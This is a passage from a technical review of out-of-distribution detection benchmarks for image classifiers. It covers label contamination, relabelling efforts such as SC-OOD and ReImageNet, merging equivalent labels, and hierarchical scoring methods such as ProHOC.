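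Removing ambiguity can explain very little of this. The NINCO paper found ID objects in 4.9% of the images it sampled from OpenImage-O, so the dataset was already fairly clean. AUROC is an average over OOD images, so these images can change the gap between two detectors by at most 4.9 points, and only if one detector ranks all of them perfectly and the other gets every one wrong. If the detectors differed by 20 points on the contaminated images, the effect on the gap would be about one point.

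The differences among the leading detectors also shrank in ImageNet-OOD, which is the opposite of what cleaning should do. A detector that recognises ID objects well loses points on a contaminated test, so cleaning should increase its lead. *In or Out?* reports larger differences between MSP and the Mahalanobis score after cleaning four older test sets.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to covariate shift. They looked for images that MSP scored as in-distribution and a newer detector scored as OOD. ViM tended to reject images that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject images that look like text. Both kinds were more prominent in OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source. If they are right, the newer detectors did well on OpenImage-O partly because they responded to an unusual style of picture.

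Two further experiments support the claim that these detectors respond strongly to style. In one, the researchers divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ID classes, into 100 groups each by the images' distance from their nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured distance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At equal distances, the Energy detector, which combines all the logits into one score, separated the renditions from ordinary ID photographs better than it separated the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. In a linear fit, the gap was about 0.1 in AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1. The gap was also significant for ViM and ReAct, but not for MSP.

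The other experiment used networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned any classes, so a detector should score at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored blurred ID photographs as OOD and noisy ones as more in-distribution than clean ones. This is good evidence that ImageNet-OOD contains little covariate shift of the kind an untrained network can detect. It is weaker evidence about OpenImage-O, which was not included in that experiment. Running OpenImage-O through the same random networks would be an easy way to test the explanation.

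Another possible explanation is that ImageNet-OOD's classes are harder, because they are siblings of ID classes, while OpenImage-O has no such restriction. NINCO offers a partial check because its images mostly come from outside ImageNet. If a change of source were enough to put the newer detectors ahead, they should lead on NINCO too. But for a ResNet-50 without extra pretraining, Max-Logit, Energy and ViM all come within 0.3 points of MSP's AUROC of 81.5%. For a vision transformer, Max-Logit improved on MSP mainly in NINCO's easier classes and gave no advantage in the hardest ones, which also fits the explanation that harder classes are responsible.

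This comparison is also imperfect. The two papers used different trained versions of the ResNet-50, and on NINCO two other kinds of detector, a relative form of the Mahalanobis score and a pair based on cosine similarity, beat MSP by three to four points. Still, the comparison suggests that covariate shift is only part of the explanation and that some of the lead vanished because the classes got closer. Neither explanation depends much on the removal of near-miss labels.

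The result also comes from 13 networks without broader pretraining, and such pretraining makes a large difference to detectors that use features. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MSP accepted 51.9% of NINCO's images at the usual threshold, averaged over classes, and the Mahalanobis score accepted 27.5%. Newer detectors can therefore be useful with that model, even if the ImageNet-OOD table seems to suggest otherwise.

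### What exclusion costs

Both datasets depend on the judgement of a few researchers. The NINCO team defends this by arguing that its decisions are more consistent because it researched each ambiguous case itself, whereas other teams had passed the cleaning to crowdworkers or students. That seems fair for the cases the team describes, such as the elephant seal's missing ears. Doubtful images are also not very common. When the same team surveyed older test sets, it set aside at most 6.7% of a sample as unclear.

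More seriously, dropping doubtful images makes the test easier, because detectors are most likely to get images near the boundary of a class wrong. A classifier in use will receive violas whether or not a test designer can label them. Rozumnyi and colleagues put more effort into identifying each image, using expert annotators, AI models and reverse image search, and kept it only if they could assign it a specific class outside the label set. For the best supervised detectors, they report an FPR95 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO. Part of that difference must come from how they found their images, all of which had fooled ImageNet's original labellers, so dropping doubtful images from NINCO can't account for all of it.

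Removing classes and images also makes the test set smaller. With about 92 images in a NINCO class, a measured FPR95 of 50% for that class has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. More photographs of the same 64 classes would reduce that error, but the average over classes would still depend on which 64 the makers chose. They therefore publish the result for every class, so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them. They also released 2,715 verified OOD images from their survey of eleven older test sets, and these images led to similar overall conclusions about methods and models.

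ImageNet-OOD has ten times as many classes as NINCO but contains no living animals, although roughly 400 of the 1,000 ID classes are animals. A detector could fail on every unfamiliar animal without lowering its score. ImageNet-OOD also applies its rule against organisms inconsistently, since its list includes nurses, astronauts, pumpkins and onions, and WordNet files people and plants under "organism" too. Over half of NINCO's classes come from wildlife photographs, so the two datasets complement each other fairly well.

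To include animals, NINCO draws its images from a mixture of sources. Yang and colleagues object that this mixture risks covariate shift, and that NINCO's small number of images and classes adds to the risk. The NINCO paper did not measure the shift directly. It did reach similar conclusions on cleaned versions of older test sets, which is some reassurance because several of those sets came from ImageNet-21K.

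Drawing OOD images only from ImageNet-21K creates a different problem when a network was pretrained on that collection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *ICONIC-444* that such a network may already have trained on images similar to those in ImageNet-OOD, which would inflate its score. It may even have trained on the same photographs, labeled with their OOD classes, because ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K. This problem didn't affect the 13 networks in the original experiment, but it will often affect large pretrained classifiers.

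The NINCO paper also tested whether pretrained models had a bigger advantage on NINCO classes that exist in ImageNet-21K than on the other NINCO classes, using an ImageNet-21K classifier to help identify the overlap. It found no substantial difference. But some models without pretraining also scored quite differently on the two groups, so the groups weren't equally hard, and the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The test also covers only knowledge of the class, not the effect of having trained on the test image itself.

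### Exclusion in other benchmarks

Some benchmarks now routinely filter out overlapping classes. For tests of CIFAR-100 classifiers, *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 of the 10,000 test images in Tiny ImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, because their classes overlapped with those of CIFAR-100.

Object detection has been slower to change. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels the box. The standard OOD test takes its ID classes from PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 everyday categories, or from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. Its OOD images come from MS-COCO and OpenImages. These images are assumed to contain no ID objects, so every box the detector draws on them counts as a mistake.

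Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found people or parts of people in 106 of the OOD images, dining tables in 142 and other ID objects in four. "Person" and "dining table" are PASCAL-VOC classes. The tables had been missed because the source collections label the objects on a table, such as a fork or a pizza, but not the table itself. A detector lost points when it drew a box around one of these tables and labelled it correctly.

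They removed the overlaps in two passes, first by label and then by eye. Their lists show why the second pass was necessary. "Spoon" and "fork" appear both among the labels that overlap with "dining table" and among those merely close to it, presumably because some pictures of a fork show the table and others don't. They then added new images and sorted the ones for PASCAL-VOC into near and far groups, with the fox counted as near "dog" and the zebra as near "horse". Their benchmark has 7,767 images.

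In a second audit the same year, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) also counted ID objects in the OOD sets. The original test remains in use despite both audits. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) cite both but still evaluate on the standard benchmark, describing its OOD images as ones that "contain no object of an ID class". They report that their method has the highest AUROC among those that use no external model, between 91.5% and 97.5% depending on the pair of datasets.

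Comparability is a likely reason for keeping the old images. For several older methods with no public implementation for object detection, Lee and colleagues copied the scores published with the original benchmark. Those scores would not apply to a cleaned set, and replacing them would require reimplementing each method.

Lee and colleagues did run a useful check for covariate shift. For each detected object, they placed a box of the same size on an empty part of the same image and scored that too. An empty patch contains no object, so a sound score should separate ID from OOD patches no better than chance. In three of the four pairings, the AUROC was within six points of 50%. With PASCAL-VOC as ID and OpenImages as OOD, it was 73.5%, so the score partly reflected differences between the two collections' backgrounds. Removing every person and table from the OOD images would not fix this.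 They also cite an analysis with a result similar to that of ImageNet-OOD, in which the advantage of one well-known method largely disappeared when the ID and OOD objects both came from MS-COCO.

### New photographs from a sorting machine

Krumpl and colleagues consider NINCO too small and ImageNet-OOD too close to common pretraining data. Neither of these cleaned ImageNet sets lets a tester control how fine-grained the ID and OOD classes are. They therefore made a dataset of over 3.1 million new photographs in 444 classes, of which 387 are foods, such as grains, nuts and pasta, and 57 are non-foods, such as glass and stones.

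An industrial sorting machine drops the objects past a camera in front of a plain blue background, so no ID object can appear behind them. The researchers ran one class at a time and inspected and cleaned the machine after every run. They bought most foods from shops and many grains directly from suppliers or plant breeders, so the labels come from where the objects were bought and nobody has to guess a class from a picture. Together, these steps remove most of the contamination that NINCO's makers had to search for.

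But a reliable label doesn't guarantee that the image shows what distinguishes one class from another. The dataset includes 12 types of wheat, some of which only an expert could tell apart. The supplier knows which is which, but if the visible differences are too slight, an image of one wheat poses the same problem as a photograph of a viola. The domain is also very narrow, since images of small objects falling past a blue screen can't show how an ImageNet classifier will treat a puffin. Krumpl and colleagues offer the dataset as a complement to existing tests, not a replacement.

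The researchers describe all 444 classes as mutually exclusive, but 53 of the classes consist of items they damaged on purpose, such as pasta with holes drilled in it. In each of the four test tasks, every food class outside the ID set is near-OOD, so drilled pasta can be OOD when intact pasta is ID. Drilled pasta still fits the dictionary definition of pasta, so NINCO's keyword rule would exclude it from the test, but a food-sorting plant needs its machine to reject it.

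## Relabelling images and merging equivalent labels

If a tester deletes a photograph of a rainbow lorikeet, a detector can no longer lose points for accepting it as a lorikeet, but the tester never finds out whether the detector would have accepted it. The tester can instead keep the photograph and correct its label, either by counting it as ID, so that the detector gains points for accepting it, or by crediting every label that fits the picture.

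### Moving dogs to the ID side

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, relabelled the OOD sets commonly used with CIFAR-10. One of these, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes, including golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and standard poodles, which overlap with CIFAR-10's "dog" class. The usual test treated everything in Tiny ImageNet as OOD, so a perfect detector had to accept dogs from CIFAR-10 and reject dogs from Tiny ImageNet. The researchers considered this goal impractical and called their revised benchmark SC-OOD.

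They first moved whole classes to the ID side, such as six dog breeds into "dog" and tabby, Egyptian and Persian cats into "cat". They then searched the remaining classes for individual images that showed an ID object, such as a dog in a bucket. In all, they moved 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 images (12.1%), although the paper's introduction puts the overlap at "around 15%".

The number of images to move depends on the ID classes. The researchers moved only two of 10,000 LSUN scenes when CIFAR-10 was the ID set, but 2,429 when it was CIFAR-100, which has classes such as "bed" and "bridge". They moved no images between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because they regarded the two as disjoint, so a "pickup truck" from CIFAR-100 still counts as OOD for a classifier that has learned "truck".

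### Why the corrected scores were worse

FPR95 rose sharply after relabelling, even though relabelling removes correct answers from the list of errors. For ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before taking the top softmax probability, it rose from 0.46% on the old Tiny ImageNet test to 55.0% on the new one. For the energy score, it rose from 1.56% to 50.6%.

Detectors could do well on the old test by recognising where an image came from. Suppose a detector rejects every Tiny ImageNet image because of some quirk of that collection, so its FPR95 on the old test is zero. If it still rejects all of them on the new test, it accepts at most 10,000 of the 11,207 ID images, or 89.2%. To reach 95% it must accept 10,647, so the threshold has to fall until at least 647 of the relabelled images pass. If the detector can't tell ImageNet's dogs from ImageNet's teapots,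 about 54% of each will pass, which makes its FPR95 about 54%.

That figure is close to the published ones, but partly by coincidence, because the researchers also changed two other things. They replaced Tiny ImageNet's test images with its validation images, which have public labels, and they shrank the images differently. The method behind the older files copies single pixels, which leaves a grainy image, whereas the new one blends neighbouring pixels, which gives a smoother image more like CIFAR-10's. An appendix gives FPR95 after each change. MCD, the third detector in the table, trains two output layers to disagree about unfamiliar images.

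| Tiny ImageNet images used | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, grainy | 0.46% | 1.56% | 0.01% |
| Validation images, grainy | 14.3% | 22.8% | 59.1% |
| Validation images, smooth | 49.9% | 45.6% | 61.5% |
| Validation images, smooth and relabelled | 55.0% | 50.6% | 68.6% |

Relabelling added only about five points for ODIN and the energy score, and seven for MCD. For ODIN, most of the rise came from the smoother resizing, so its nearly perfect score had depended largely on grain in the images. The effect of switching to the validation images is odd, since both splits cover the same 200 classes. Something else about the older test files may have made them easier to detect.

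The last five points still support the explanation about sources. The threshold fell, so the detector must have accepted fewer than 95% of the relabelled images at its old threshold. ImageNet's dogs and other relabelled images must therefore have scored lower than CIFAR-10's own images. They probably still scored higher than the rest of Tiny ImageNet, because AUROC rose slightly for ODIN (88.3% to 88.8%) and the energy score (90.2% to 90.4%). FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC to a small group of low-scoring ID images.

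In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between dog images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The images' distances from the nearest class average in a network's feature space differed greatly between the two datasets. Their energy scores differed much less, so the choice of score affects how strongly a detector responds to an image's source dataset.

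### Relabelling during training

The same mistake can occur in training. For some detectors, the classifier also trains on an extra collection of unlabelled images, where it must spread its probability evenly over all classes. If the collection contains dogs, the classifier learns to make less confident predictions on dogs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training this way with Tiny ImageNet as the extra collection lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 91.9%.

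Their remedy sorts all the training images into 1,000 groups by their features. If more than 80% of a group has the same ID label, the unlabelled images in that group get that label too. This filter lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 50.5% to 40.9%, and accuracy recovered slightly to 92.3%.

But Lu and colleagues found that the grouping gave the right label to fewer than 1% of the unlabelled ID images in each pass through the data, so much of the benefit must have come from something other than correct labels. Even a wrong ID label may help, because it stops the training from teaching the classifier to be unsure about that image. Correct labels do help more, since FPR95 kept falling as Lu and colleagues supplied more true labels.

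### Why later benchmarks went back to deletion

*OpenOOD* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) deleted the 1,207 images that SC-OOD had moved. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) deletes 1,203, and a detector paper, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), follows the same protocol. It attributes the removal to "duplication with CIFAR", although the two collections share classes, not photographs.

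Deletion doesn't test whether a detector accepts unfamiliar-looking dogs, so Zhang and colleagues added a separate test for this, called full-spectrum detection. Its ID test set also includes images of known classes with an altered appearance, such as a blurry dog. This seems better than SC-OOD's approach, because a tester who runs both versions can see separately how well a detector rejects new classes and how much its performance drops when known classes look different. SC-OOD combines both in one number, with weights that depend on how many dogs and cats Tiny ImageNet happens to contain.

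### Relabelling the ImageNet validation set

The ID side of a test can also need correction. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images, the usual ID test set, to create ReImageNet.

Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling, they studied the pictures in each class and rewrote its definition where the name didn't fit. "Ear, spike, capitulum", for instance, officially refers to spikes of grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn. The annotators then drew a box around each ImageNet-1K object that a viewer would notice immediately. They had first tried to mark every visible object, but the labels depended on how far each annotator zoomed in.

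| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid label, not the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid labels, not including the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid label | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The paper reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8% of images with no valid label, so 8.3% of all images show an ID class but have the wrong ID label.

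The effect of these errors depends on the OOD test. One photograph in the "horned viper" class shows a sidewinder, which has its own ImageNet-1K class. Both classes are ID, so the error doesn't affect new-class detection. But in failure detection, the classifier's correct answer "sidewinder" counts as wrong, and accepting it lowers the detector's score.

In new-class detection, a good detector should reject the images with no valid label, but the test counts each rejection as a missed ID image. FPR95 allows the detector to reject 5% of the ID set, or 2,500 images. If it correctly rejects all 1,886 images with no valid label, it can reject only 614 of the other 48,114. It must then accept 98.7% of the real ID images instead of 95%, which requires a lower threshold and lets in more OOD images. This is a worst case, since no real detector will reject all 1,886, and some of them may be ID. Rozumnyi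 and colleagues rechecked 2,597 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as uncertain or outside the label set, and found an ID object in 962.

### Accepting every label that fits

ReImageNet scores a classifier against a set of acceptable answers. For an image i, let L_i be the labels from the annotators and p_i the classifier's answer. Let E be a list of pairs of equivalent classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". The score is then

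L*_i = L_i plus every class that E pairs with a class in L_i

α_i = 1 if p_i is in L*_i, and 0 otherwise

Acc = (sum of α_i) / (number of images)

where both the sum and the count leave out images with no valid label. If the annotators mark a laptop and a desk, the classifier gets full credit for "laptop", "notebook computer" or "desk". It gets nothing for any other answer, whereas scoring by class hierarchy can give partial credit.

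Sub-types need a one-way rule, because a broader label is true of a narrower class but not the reverse. ReImageNet adds the broader labels automatically, so a picture of an agaric also gets the label "mushroom", but an ordinary mushroom doesn't get "agaric". A tester could extend this rule, and the rule for merging equivalent labels, to OOD labels. "Organ pipe" would become equivalent to "organ", and every rainbow lorikeet would also count as a lorikeet. Neither rule would determine whether images with a broader OOD label, such as "frozen dessert", show an in-distribution class, so someone would still have to look at them.

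Merging labels at the grading stage doesn't fix the detector's score. When a classifier splits its probability between "laptop" and "notebook computer", the maximum softmax probability is still low, as it was for the long-tusked elephant. To correct this, an engineer would have to add the probabilities of equivalent classes before taking the largest.

### Which models gain

ReImageNet's labels help some kinds of model much more than others. Multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, gained most. Image-text models, which compare an image with each class name, gained less. Models that had used ImageNet-1K's training labels gained least.

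| Kind of model | Models tested | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 | 5.1 to 6.1 |
| Image-text models | SigLIP, two sizes of SigLIP 2 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Models using ImageNet-1K training labels | DINOv3, EfficientNetV2, EfficientNet-L2, EVA-02 | 0.05 to 1.2 |

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, found the same pattern on 625 of the classes. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and PaliGemma 2 gained 10.8, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. The researchers applied the list of equivalent classes to both the old and new labels, so the gains came from corrected and additional labels rather than from merging.

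A likely reason is that supervised models learn from the training images how the dataset is labelled, including the mistakes. On ReImageNet images with one valid label, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9% when the original label was right. When it was wrong, EVA-02 drops to 35.6% and GPT-5.4 to 46.1%.

The earlier study counted any answer as correct on the 1,345 images that had no valid label, although a system should reject those images in an OOD test. The rule also favours weak models. Without those images, PaliGemma 2's score on the new labels falls from 47.9% to 45.6%, while GPT-4o's falls only from 82.4% to 81.6%. ReImageNet leaves such images out of the score, which is fairer.

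Even careful relabelling doesn't give one definitive score. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02 against the labels from two 2020 projects, each of which had relabelled a different part of the validation set. The model scored 96.3% with one project's labels and 84.7% with the other's, but it scored about 91% on both parts with either the original labels or ReImageNet's. The gap therefore comes mainly from the relabellers' decisions, not the choice of images.

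### What permissive scoring can hide

Kisel and colleagues explain why they treated each of 12 pairs of classes as equivalent, and the reasons vary. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" now mean the same thing. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images collected for that ImageNet class show ordinary sunglasses, so the distinction was lost. A breastplate covers only the front of the body and a cuirass covers the back too, but most photographs show the front.

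"Bookstore" and "library" are different places that often look alike inside. Merging the two labels is reasonable for a photograph that shows only shelves, but it also applies to every other picture in the two classes, including one with a cash register in view. A classifier that called every library a bookstore would lose no points, so a user who needed the distinction couldn't tell from the score that the model fails to make it. Merging "lakeshore" and "seashore" causes the same problem. A tester could avoid it by accepting both answers only for images in which an annotator can't tell which is right.

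Accepting a label for any object in a crowded picture can also be too generous. One ReImageNet image with the original label "computer mouse" has eight valid labels, including "desk", "T-shirt" and "window shade". On images with several labels, GPT-5.4 gives a valid answer 77.2% of the time but names the largest object only 51.2% of the time. For EVA-02 the figures are 91.1% and 58.8%. The gap between the two figures shows how much of each model's score depends on accepting answers about other objects. The lower figures aren't error rates, because the largest object isn't always the subject.

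Volkov and colleagues use a stricter test on 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy falls from 91.4% on full images to 77.8% on the crops, and the larger SigLIP 2 model overtakes it with 78.9%. Some of that change comes from the cropping, because supervised models train on whole pictures and lose useful context.

### Label errors in robustness sets

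Researchers also test classifiers on sets that pair ImageNet's classes with different images. ImageNet-V2 imitates the original collection process. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a classifier got wrong, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain artworks and drawings. ObjectNet varies the angle and background of everyday objects, and CounterAnimal shows animals in settings that can lead a model to misclassify them. Full-spectrum tests need such altered ID images, so errors in their labels matter for those tests too.

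Relabelling all six sets by hand would take a lot of work, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors with two models, GPT-5.4 and the larger SigLIP 2, which tend to make mistakes on different images. They kept only the images on which the models agreed. On ImageNet-1K, they checked the shared answers against ReImageNet's labels to find how often the two models are wrong together. On each of the other sets, they counted how often the shared answer differed from the set's own label, and attributed any excess over the ImageNet-1K rate to bad labels.

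The models agreed on 6,801 ImageNet-V2 images, and their answer differed from the label on 11.15% of them. On ImageNet-1K, their shared answers were wrong 4.74% of the time. The difference is 6.41 percentage points, which amounts to about 436 bad labels among the 6,801 images.

| Set | Shared answer differs from label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet-1K, same classes | Estimated bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
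| ImageNet-V2 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 of 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 of 50,889 |
| ObjectNet | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 of 18,574 |
| CounterAnimal | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 of 13,334 |

The rates in the first column are 1.7 to 5.8 times those in the second, which the paper describes as errors spreading at that multiple of the ImageNet-1K rate. That rate is the two models' shared error rate under corrected labels, not the 12% of ImageNet-1K labels that were wrong. If it were the 12%, about 70% of ImageNet-A's labels would be wrong, but the estimate is about 6%.

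The method assumes that the two models are wrong together equally often on every set. This is doubtful for drawings and for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen for being difficult. On ReImageNet's own toys, drawings and other renditions, GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points below its average for single-label images and SigLIP 2 scored 3.8 points below. If the models share more mistakes on such pictures, the method counts the extra shared mistakes as bad labels.

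The comparison is also uneven if the other sets list only one label per image, because the ImageNet-1K baseline accepts several. If a picture of a laptop on a desk is labelled "desk" and both models answer "laptop", the method counts a bad label, although "desk" is correct but incomplete. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds because they exclude every image on which the models disagree. Since the method has two likely sources of overcounting, it seems safer to treat the results as rough estimates.

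### Labels made with help from models

In ReImageNet's first labelling pass, the software showed annotators the top 20 predictions of an image-text model. In a second pass, which was still under way when the paper appeared, annotators see answers from multimodal language models. These suggestions are optional and anonymous, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that they may nudge annotators towards certain labels. Those labels are then used to score models of the same kinds.

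Kisel and colleagues rechecked the 2,972 images whose new labels didn't include the original one. They showed annotators the original and new labels along with the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, without saying which was which. With the revised labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted its answer, alone or with others, about half the time.

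The rise could mean that GPT-4o had found real mistakes, that its suggestions had swayed the annotators, or both. An experiment with text suggests that such suggestions can sway people strongly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled material that called for subjective judgement, and those who saw a language model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The effect on ReImageNet is probably smaller, because its annotators were trained and deciding whether a picture shows a laptop is less subjective.

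There is also some direct evidence that nudging doesn't explain the whole pattern of gains. GPT-4o's 6.0-point gain in the earlier study came from labels that annotators had finished before they saw its answers. Kisel and colleagues also tested models on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o gained 20.1 points and the image-text models gained 17.6 to 23.9, while the models that had used ImageNet-1K's training labels gained 5.0 to 8.8. The sample is small, though, and covers four unusually muddled classes. A more direct check would be to hide the suggestions for a random half of the images and compare how often each model agrees with the two sets of labels.

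## Scoring answers by their place in a class hierarchy

Relabelling works when some ID label fits the picture. No ID label fits a photograph of a junco, a small North American sparrow, if the classifier's labels include robin and ostrich but not junco. An ordinary OOD test counts only a rejection as correct and treats every other answer as equally wrong. But "bird" is a correct answer for the junco, though it is broader than any label in the set. If the classifier may answer with broader categories, a tester can measure how far its answer is from the correct one in the class hierarchy.

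Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out this task for image classifiers in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*. They pointed out that an ordinary detector doesn't show whether an unfamiliar cat-like animal is a new kind of cat or a new kind of animal. Their ImageNet test had 1,000 ID classes, 396 broader categories and about 16,000 OOD classes. When they adjusted the classifier to label half of the ID images correctly, their best method found the right broader category for 18.8% of the OOD images.

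### Distance in a small tree

The ID classes form the leaves of a tree, and the broader categories that contain them are its internal nodes. The true label of an OOD image is its closest ancestor in this tree. The hierarchical distance between two nodes is the number of edges, or parent-to-child links, on the shortest path between them.

In an example tree, "animal" is at the top, with "bird" and "mammal" below it. The leaves under "bird" are "robin" and "ostrich", and those under "mammal" are "dog" and "cat". The tester has held out the junco, so its true label is "bird".

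| Answer for the junco | Path from "bird" | Distance | Ordinary OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | none | 0 | correct, since it names no ID class |
| animal | up to "animal" | 1 | correct, since it names no ID class |
| robin | down to "robin" | 1 | wrong |
| dog | up to "animal", down to "mammal" and "dog" | 3 | wrong |

If the correct label is "junco", the ordinary test gives "robin" and "dog" the same mark, although "robin" is much closer to the truth. Counting edges in the hierarchy gives "robin" a better score than "dog". But it also gives "animal" and "robin" the same score, although a junco is an animal and not a robin.

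A tester can tell these errors apart by splitting the distance between the answer and the true label at their lowest common ancestor (LCA), the deepest node that contains both. The number of edges from the LCA down to the answer measures over-prediction, meaning that the answer is too specific. The number of edges from the LCA down to the true label measures under-prediction. If the true label is "bird", "robin" over-predicts by one edge, "animal" under-predicts by one, and "dog" over-predicts by two and under-predicts by one.

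### A classifier that stops partway down

Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, built a classifier that can answer with any node in the class hierarchy. A ResNet-50 extracts features from the image, and a separate softmax at each internal node divides the probability among that node's children. A node's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path from the top node to it. If "bird" gets 0.9 at the top node and "robin" gets 0.6 at the "bird" node, "robin" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

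The system finds the most probable leaf, follows the path to it from the top, and stops before the first node whose probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would answer "bird" because the probability of "robin" is too low. The researchers set the threshold using only ID images.

Training can also lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar objects. An extra term in the training objective pushes each node to split its probability evenly when an image doesn't belong under it. For example, a photograph of a dog trains the "bird" node to give robins and ostriches equal probability. Images from ID classes thus replace the OOD images that the training data lacks.

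The researchers held out some ImageNet-1K classes and trained every network from scratch on the rest, because the publicly available networks had already learned the held-out classes. Their smaller test held out 17 of 100 classes. With one threshold for the whole tree, the system chose exactly the right node for 73% of the OOD images and 74% of the ID images.

The 73% is less impressive than it looks because 15 of the 17 held-out classes came from large branches that the researchers had removed near the top of the tree. The correct answer was therefore usually a very broad category. Only two of the classes were close relatives of ID classes, as the junco is.

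Stopping early also lowered ID accuracy, from 82.8% to 74.5% in a version with a separate threshold at each node. The average distance hardly changed, at 0.40 edges, because the system also gave broader answers for many images it would otherwise have misclassified. Errors on ID images were mostly under-predictions by one edge, while those on OOD images were mostly over-predictions.

The tree did not make the classifier better at simply rejecting close neighbours. In the larger test, which held out 229 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, the best hierarchical score had an AUROC of 72.7% on the most fine-grained OOD classes, compared with 74.3% for MSP, the simple baseline, and 76.3% for ODIN. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues similarly found in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) that training with a hierarchy could improve the detection of distant classes but had little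 effect on close ones. The main reasons to use a hierarchy are therefore that it allows more informative answers and a fairer way to score them.

### ProHOC and the "unknown here" outcome

In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) wanted a system that needs no thresholds. They train one network for each depth of the tree. In the small tree, one network learns only to separate birds from mammals, and another learns to tell the four leaves apart.

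They reason that networks trained at different levels of the hierarchy rely on different features. A network that separates cats from dogs may use the shape of the ears and tail, while one that separates breeds may use fur patterns. An unseen breed of cat should get a confident "cat" from the broad network and an uncertain answer from the breed-level one. They checked this by comparing the broad networks with a leaf-level network whose probabilities they added within each category. On aircraft, the broad networks put 67.3% of OOD images in the right category, against 50.3% for the leaf-level network. On the other two datasets, the gain was less than three percentage points.

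Each internal node also has an extra outcome, which means that the object belongs there but to none of the known children. No training images exist for this outcome, so ProHOC calculates its probability from the next network down:

s = H + (1 − P)

p(unknown here) = s / (s + P)

Here P is the total probability that the next network assigns to the node's children, and H is the entropy of the split between them. H is zero if one child gets all of P and grows as the split becomes more even. A child with probability p gets p / (s + P).

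Suppose that for a junco, the upper-level network gives "bird" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.1, and the leaf network gives "robin" 0.70, "ostrich" 0.15, "dog" 0.10 and "cat" 0.05. At the "bird" node, P is 0.85 and H is about 0.47, so s is about 0.62. "Unknown bird" therefore gets 0.62/1.47, or 0.42, while "robin" gets 0.48 and "ostrich" 0.10. Multiplying each by the 0.9 for "bird", and repeating the calculation for "mammal", gives the probabilities in the table.

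| What the image may show | Probability | Distance if the answer is "robin" | Distance if the answer is "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| unknown bird | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| ostrich | 0.09 | 2 | 1 |
| unknown mammal | 0.09 | 3 | 2 |
| dog or cat | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected distance | | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The expected distance of an answer c is the sum of p(k) × dist(c, k) over every possibility k. "Robin" is the most probable outcome, but "bird" has the smaller expected distance, so ProHOC outputs "bird". On all three datasets tested, this rule lowered the average distance by 0.04 to 0.07 edges compared with choosing the most probable outcome, and slightly raised accuracy.

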